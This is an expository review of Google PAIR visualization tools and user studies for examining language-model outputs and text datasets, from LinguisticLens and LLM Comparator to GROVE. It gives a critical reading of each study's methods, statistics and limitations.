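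Google PAIR has since published Wordcraft's code, so anyone can replace the built-in examples with their own. The code now runs on Gemini but is not an officially supported product. Newer writing tools give people other ways to direct a model. *Vistoria* (2025) combines text with images, *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) adds on-screen controls, and *CRAFT* (2026) moves fiction writing to smart glasses. The studies are still small. The first two had 12 participants each, and *CRAFT*'s field trials had eight writers and 24 sessions, with no comparison to ordinary writing.

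### Finding repetition in generated text

Prompts with examples can also produce data. A developer who needs 500 music requests to train a recommendation system can write five or ten, and a language model will continue the list. The new requests may copy the old ones in ways that are hard to notice. A request such as "music that sounds like nature" is fine on its own, but a hundred with the same grammar may teach the system little beyond that pattern.

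Reif, Kahng and Petridis (2023) introduced LinguisticLens, a tool for spotting near-duplicates in text generated by language models, in *Visualizing Linguistic Diversity of Text Datasets Synthesized by Large Language Models*. They had first talked to several engineers and researchers at Google who generated data, and near-duplicates were among the most common difficulties. The user loads a file and chooses whether to group the texts by grammar, wording or meaning. Each group becomes a column with words colored by part of speech, so repeated grammar shows up as repeated stripes. A heading shows a frequent pattern, such as "music you can VERB to", and hovering over a word highlights words with the same grammatical role in other texts.

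To compare two texts by wording or grammar, the program counts the words or parts of speech they share, singly and in runs of two or three, and divides by the length of the longer text. For example, "music that sounds like nature" and "songs that feel like summer" share two of five words, which gives a score of 0.4 if only single words are counted. They share all five parts of speech, which gives a score of 1. Embeddings are less useful for finding this kind of repetition because they mix meaning with grammar. The program then repeatedly merges the most similar texts into groups. Texts that fit nowhere end up together in the last group, where users can easily look for outliers.

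The team tried LinguisticLens on two sets of 500 generated texts. They found many variations on "what is your favorite" among the lines of dialogue, and a group of music requests asking for the best music of the 70s, the 90s and so on. The user wanted more of the repetition in the music requests, to cover every decade. Similarity scores can't be used to distinguish useful repetition from harmful repetition, which is a good reason to have a person look at the data.

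Reif and colleagues did not run these case studies with domain experts. They also did not test whether removing the duplicates improved the model, which is the practical reason for looking for them. The interface works best with texts of fewer than ten tokens, so it would not suit most current language model output. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) instead sets up measures of diversity for whole collections of model output in English. Such measures can handle far more text and allow comparisons between models, but somebody still has to decide how much diversity a given task needs.

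### Counting what a dataset contains

AutoHistograms shows users what a text dataset contains. Emily Reif and Crystal Qian, who contributed equally, described it with two co-authors in *Automatic Histograms* (2024). The program collects the 2,000 most frequent nouns and numbers, groups them by their embeddings, has a language model name each group, and draws a bar chart for each. For a medical dataset, one chart might show infectious diseases, with bars for "covid 19" and "the flu". Clicking a bar brings up the texts that contain the term.

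Users can also ask for a category that the program missed. If someone types "body parts", a language model lists some examples, which don't have to appear in the dataset. The program averages their embeddings and finds the terms in the dataset closest to that average. The user then decides which of these terms belong, and the program draws the new chart.

The team tried the tool with ten people at a large technology company who built or studied text datasets. Most usually examined data by scanning a spreadsheet. After a five-minute demonstration, each spent 20 minutes exploring a chatbot's answers to medical questions while thinking aloud. Nobody told them the subject, but all ten identified it quickly. Six remarked that "cancer" appeared 144 times, 130 more than the next disease. Four looked for "advice", which soon led participants to worrying answers such as "I'm not a doctor, but lemon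 and tea usually work for me."

Participants disagreed about the vaguer charts, with titles such as "things" and "ways". People who built tools doubted these were relevant, while those who analyzed data liked them because they might contain surprises. Many also wanted to combine categories with AND and OR, which the tool did not support.

The sessions show that people can learn AutoHistograms in minutes and use it to find real problems in data. They do not show that it is better than spreadsheets, because no comparison group used spreadsheets, or what people missed, because nobody had a list of the problems in the data. The design may also hide some of the small groups of unusual texts that Reif and colleagues wanted users to find, such as fringe medical advice. A rare remedy could easily fall outside the 2,000 most frequent terms and never appear in an automatic chart.

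### LLM Comparator and the judge's reasons

To check whether a changed model is better than the old version, developers can run a side-by-side evaluation, in which both versions answer the same prompts and a judge compares the answers. Human judges are expensive, so a third language model often does the judging and gives a short reason for each verdict. In *LLM Comparator* (2024), Minsuk Kahng, Wexler and eight colleagues, including Reif, presented a tool for investigating why a model received its score.

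A verdict that answer A is better counts as 1, and a verdict that it is much better counts as 1.5. Verdicts for B have the same values but are negative. The judge usually rates each pair several times. A wins if the average is above 0.3, B wins if it is below −0.3, and anything between is a tie. If four of six ratings call A better and two call B much better, the average is (4 × 1 − 2 × 1.5) / 6, or about 0.17, which is a tie even though most of the ratings favored A. A single win rate for thousands of prompts does not show the many cases like this.

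One participant in the team's study saw in the chart of win rates by prompt type that one category had a much higher rate than the others, and filtered the data to that category. One group of the judge's most common reasons there concerned conciseness. The participant then wrote a small function to count the words in each answer, and found some very short, problematic answers that the overall score would not have revealed.

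Another participant saw that the score favored the old model and began by reading the new model's worst-rated answers. One contained only code, while the old model's answer also explained the code. The participant then filtered for coding prompts and found several similar cases. The judge's reasons fit this pattern, with "Provide clear explanations" appearing much more often in favor of the old model.

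Six of the team's colleagues at Google took part, all with recent experience of these evaluations. Each spent about 45 minutes analyzing a recent evaluation of their own. This makes the study realistic, but some had used earlier versions of the tool, and no one checked whether their conclusions were correct or led to better models. The usage figures are more impressive. Over 400 people used LLM Comparator in its first three months, on more than 1,000 evaluations. Some of this use was probably due to convenience, because Google's evaluation systems gave users a direct link to the tool when a run finished.

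A more serious objection is that the judge's reasons may mislead, because a model generates them to justify a verdict and they need not reflect what produced it. A judge that favors long answers could still praise them for clarity. One model then condenses the reasons into bullet points, using only the ratings on the winning side, and another writes labels for groups of bullet points. The program assigns each bullet point to groups by comparing embeddings. An error at any of these stages would change the chart.

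Kahng and colleagues do not answer this objection directly, but they acknowledge that the grouping is prone to error. Users can check the judge by reading its full reasons, counting phrases or features in the answers, and comparing the two. Some participants were already wary. One read examples closely because the judge "is not always right", and another hid the scores and guessed them before looking. These checks can confirm that one model's answers contain more explanation, but they cannot show that the explanations decided the verdict. To test that, someone would have to remove the explanations from an answer and run the judge again, much as a LIT user can delete "not" from a film review.

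## Interviews and controlled experiments with people who use language models

AutoHistograms was a tool for people who examine large collections of text for their job. For *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (2024), Qian, Reif and Kahng interviewed ten such people at Google for half an hour each to learn how they normally work. Crystal Qian and Reif contributed equally to the paper. Four of the ten people interviewed built data tools, three developed models and three evaluated models. They are the same ten people who tried AutoHistograms.

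All ten participants named data quality as their biggest challenge, but they had no shared definition of it. A developer can count a classifier's right and wrong answers, but open-ended text usually has no single right answer, and one participant said that colleagues disagreed about which data was good. Everyone checked data by looking through a spreadsheet. One person would read the first ten examples "and then maybe some in the middle". Seven also wrote their own analysis code in Python notebooks.

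Both habits let people look wherever they like, which makes it easy to find what they expect. Model developers admitted that they looked at training data only when a model's outputs surprised them, so a flaw that led to unsurprising outputs could stay in the data for a long time.

Participants knew about specialized tools but had mostly not adopted them. The toolmakers thought the field was too new for people to have settled on any. The model developers thought their needs were too unusual, but the needs they listed overlapped. Six participants wanted a summary of a dataset's main features, four wanted protection against harmful content, and three wanted to see how text lengths varied. The overlap counts against the model developers' explanation, although people who want the same feature may still not take the time to learn a new tool. The interviewers worked on such tools, so their colleagues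 had some reason to be polite, which makes the complaints more believable.

### Language models as data workers

A second study, *The Evolution of LLM Adoption in Industry Data Curation Practices* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2024), examined whether people like these were using language models to do the work. It combined a survey of 84 Google employees, ten interviews and a test of two prototypes with 12 people. Reif was third of ten authors. The interviews are the same ten as in the first study, so the new evidence comes from the survey and the prototypes.

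In the spring 2023 survey, 60.7% of respondents rarely or never used language models for development tasks, and only 2.4% used them most or all of the time. Google was restricting such tools then. In the interviews, held between November 2023 and January 2024, only one person regularly used a language model for data work. By the prototype sessions later in 2024, Google had relaxed its restrictions, and many participants' teams had built their own language-model tools.

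The first prototype was a spreadsheet function that sent a cell's text to a language model with an instruction, such as "What is the tone of this text?" The second did the same in a Python notebook and could also answer questions about a whole dataset. Participants liked the spreadsheet because colleagues who didn't write code could use it, but some misunderstood it and asked for the main themes of the dataset when the model received only one cell.

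Qian and colleagues concluded that the order of steps in data analysis was changing. People who studied customer surveys used to label each response and then count the labels. Now they could ask a model for the main themes and then look up responses to support them. This is faster, but it removes the step in which somebody has to read the data. One participant had caught an error in a model's summary only because they had already read so many of the responses, and warned that a new team would not notice.

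Language models were also changing how teams labeled data. Human experts traditionally produce a "golden" dataset for training and testing models. Some teams now added "silver" labels from a language model for their most important examples. To find out whether the model labeled as well as people, they needed "super-golden" labels agreed on by a group of experts, because when a model and an ordinary rater disagree, the rater's label isn't enough to determine which is right. Super-golden labels are expensive, and one participant said even 500 examples took a long time.

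The paper did not measure a trend, although it presents these findings as rapid adoption. Its survey went to a random sample of US staff in many kinds of job, while the 12 prototype users all worked with text and some came through colleagues' referrals. The date of the prototype study is also unclear. The paper's abstract gives the second quarter of 2024, its main text gives the third, and *LLM Adoption in Data Curation Workflows* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a shorter published version that reports only the prototype study, gives the fourth. The gains in speed are participants' own estimates, and their views on accuracy were mixed.

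### Judging a model from one answer

Reading only one answer from a chatbot can give a misleading idea of what it usually writes. When Reif and colleagues repeatedly asked a model for a short biography of an invented historical figure, it named most of the figures Elara. Someone who saw only one of these biographies could not know that the model often used that name.

For *Beyond One Output*, first released in April 2026, the team interviewed 13 researchers who used language models for open-ended tasks: ten doctoral students, two industry scientists and one faculty member. They already knew that a single output could be misleading. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand in ChatGPT to look for rare behavior. Another pointed out that a single output from one model could just as well have come from a different model, which makes it hard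 to tell whether a change has had any effect.

Most participants typically looked at five to ten outputs, in notebooks or text files, and found it hard to keep track of what the outputs had in common. One had given up on variation and set the temperature to zero. Participants also had no agreed way to describe how varied a set of texts was. For example, it was unclear whether stories were similar if they were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido but had different plots. The right amount of variety depended on the task. Uniform text was a serious problem for the five participants who generated datasets. For someone building a system with many steps, one inconsistent answer could disrupt every later step.

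From these interviews the team drew six goals for a tool:

- Summarize many outputs without making people read each one.
- Show what the outputs share and where they part.
- Reveal groups of similar outputs.
- Allow comparison between prompts, models and settings.
- Keep the original text within reach.
- Let people change a prompt and see the effect at once.

The team recruited participants through personal contacts and demonstrated an early version of its graph in each interview. The interviews are good evidence that these researchers struggled to compare outputs, but weaker evidence that a graph was the right solution, because the team had already begun to build one.

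### How GROVE builds its graph

GROVE stands for Graph Representation of Output Variability and Examples. Suppose a model produces two outputs, "Elara was a gifted botanist from London" and "Edwin was a talented botanist from Paris". By default, GROVE splits each one into words at the spaces, because the team did not have access to the model's own tokens. It then links the words of each output into a chain.

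Next, it merges words from the chains that are similar in meaning and position. For each pair it computes the similarity of their embeddings and subtracts a penalty for distance:

score = similarity − (difference in position) / 20

GROVE normally merges two words if their score, which is their similarity minus a penalty for the difference in their positions, is above 0.5. Users can change this threshold. Suppose "gifted" and "talented" have a similarity of 0.62. If one is the third word of its output and the other is the seventh, the penalty is 4/20 and the score is 0.42, so they stay separate. If they are third and fourth, the penalty is 1/20 and the score is 0.57, so they merge. For very common words such as "the", which mean little by themselves, GROVE compares the words before and after them instead.

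GROVE does not merge a pair, even one with a high enough score, if doing so would create a cycle, a path that leads back to its own start. With "old and wise" and "wise and old", it can merge the two copies of "old" or the two copies of "wise", but not both. Otherwise the graph would run from "old" to "wise" and back, and it could no longer be read from left to right.

In the botanist example, the words between the names and the cities merge. GROVE collapses this unbranched stretch into one block, leaving two names on the left, "was a gifted botanist from" in the middle and two cities on the right. A reader could trace a route from Elara to Paris, although no output contained both. To prevent this mistake, GROVE draws every output as its own continuous line through the graph. Words that occur in more outputs are larger. Users can fade out rare words, open the full list of texts, or click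 on a word to highlight the outputs that contain it.

Under the merge rule's default threshold, even identical words never merge if their positions differ by ten or more, because the penalty is then at least 0.5. A name that opens one biography and first appears in the second sentence of another may therefore show up in the graph as two smaller words. The algorithm in the paper's appendix computes an ordinary word's embedding from that word alone. "Bank" beside a river and "bank" with a loan would therefore have a similarity of 1 and could merge, although BERT's embeddings could already separate such senses in 2019.

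### Three experiments against a plain list

Reif and colleagues then tested the graph with people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Participants imagined that they were game designers working on descriptions of monsters and places. Everyone did a task once with the graph and once with a plain scrolling list, with monsters in one round and places in the other. The team varied the order and the pairing of displays with topics. Most of the interviewed researchers read outputs much as they appeared in the list, so it was a fair comparison in that respect.

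In the first experiment, participants saw two sets of outputs from one prompt, generated at temperatures 0.1 apart, and chose the more diverse set. They had three minutes with each display to answer as many of these questions as they could. In the second, they studied 20 outputs from one prompt and answered questions such as which creature's name appeared most often. In the third, they saw 20 outputs from each of two hidden prompts and answered questions about the differences, such as which prompt had probably produced a given sentence.

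| Task | People recruited | People analyzed | Accuracy with graph minus accuracy with list | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging which set is more diverse | 47 | 36 | +0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 | 0.012 |
| Understanding one set | 44 | 26 | −0.057 | −0.098 to −0.015 | 0.009 |
| Comparing two sets in detail | 40 | 40 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | 0.002 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two displays were equally good. Running three experiments raises the chance of a false positive, but all three p-values are below the stricter threshold of 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The graph therefore helped people judge diversity, with about 12 more correct answers per hundred, and made them somewhat worse at the other two tasks.

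In the third experiment, participants did better with the list on questions about how often names and phrases occurred, which is surprising because GROVE is supposed to show this through the size of the words. The merge rule may partly explain the result, since it can split one name into several smaller ones, but the team did not test this. Participants also called the graph cluttered and hard to follow.

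### How much the experiments support

The paper also claims that the graph makes judging diversity faster, but this claim is weaker. Participants were 10.9 seconds faster per question on average with the graph, with a confidence interval from 21.8 seconds faster to 0.1 seconds slower (p = 0.052). These times also exclude loading and drawing the displays, which a real user would have to wait for.

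The exclusions are a bigger concern. The analysis left out 11 of 47 people in the first experiment and 18 of 44 in the second because they had not completed the task with both displays. Some had run out of time on one display, but the paper does not report which. If it was usually the graph, the people who remained were those who coped with the graph best. The analysis would then overstate the graph's lead in the first experiment and understate its deficit in the second. The third experiment excluded nobody, so its result is the most reliable.

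The team also counted the set of outputs generated at the higher temperature as the more diverse one, but a higher temperature may change only the wording. In their own example, a model asked to name a Greek god or goddess answered Zeus at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, in slightly different phrases. GROVE displays differences in wording especially well, so the experiment may have favored it. The experiment did not test whether people can see that ten differently worded stories have the same plot, which is closer to what the researchers had asked about. Reif and colleagues acknowledge that diversity depends on the prompt as well as the temperature.

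The participants also differed, since researchers had described the problem but crowdworkers tested the graph, using invented tasks and with very little practice. The team chose tasks about monsters and places because people without expertise could judge them, and argued that ordinary users also need to understand how much a model's answers vary. Those are reasonable grounds for the tasks, but they don't show whether researchers would do better with the graph in their own work. The team proposed longer studies in real use to find out.

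Some sets of outputs are too varied for the display. The team's graph of stories about Seattle, generated at temperature 1, shows readers only that the stories differ. Adding outputs makes the graph harder to read because each one needs its own line, but people miss rare behavior when they see too few. If a model does something in 5% of its answers, a sample of 20 will contain no example of it 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The team suggested drawing only some of the lines, which could mislead people, or using the model's own token probabilities.

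*Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to finding bias. Its tool, TreeTracer, merges hundreds of outputs into a tree and draws only the most common sentence structures to keep the picture readable. It merges two words only if a second language model puts them in the same category of meaning, so the two meanings of "bank" stay separate. TreeTracer also checks how likely a word was in places where the model never produced it. Suppose "she" has an average probability of 0.70 after prompts about nurses and receptionists and 0.10 after prompts about doctors and mechanics. The first group's share is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10), or 87.5%, even if "she" never appeared in a sampled text about a mechanic. So far TreeTracer has had only a preliminary user study. *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison* (Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026)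 summarizes repeated samples as visual patterns instead of showing the texts as paths, and demonstrates this in four usage scenarios.

The GROVE team mainly recommends combining the graph with the list, using the graph for the overall pattern and the list for details. Of participants' comments on such a combination, 80% were positive. But preferences were a poor guide to performance, since participants favored the graph for understanding the range of outputs in all three experiments, even though they answered more accurately with the list in two of them. GROVE already links the two views, but the team did not measure how accurately people work with both, explaining that they wanted to compare the strengths of each display separately.
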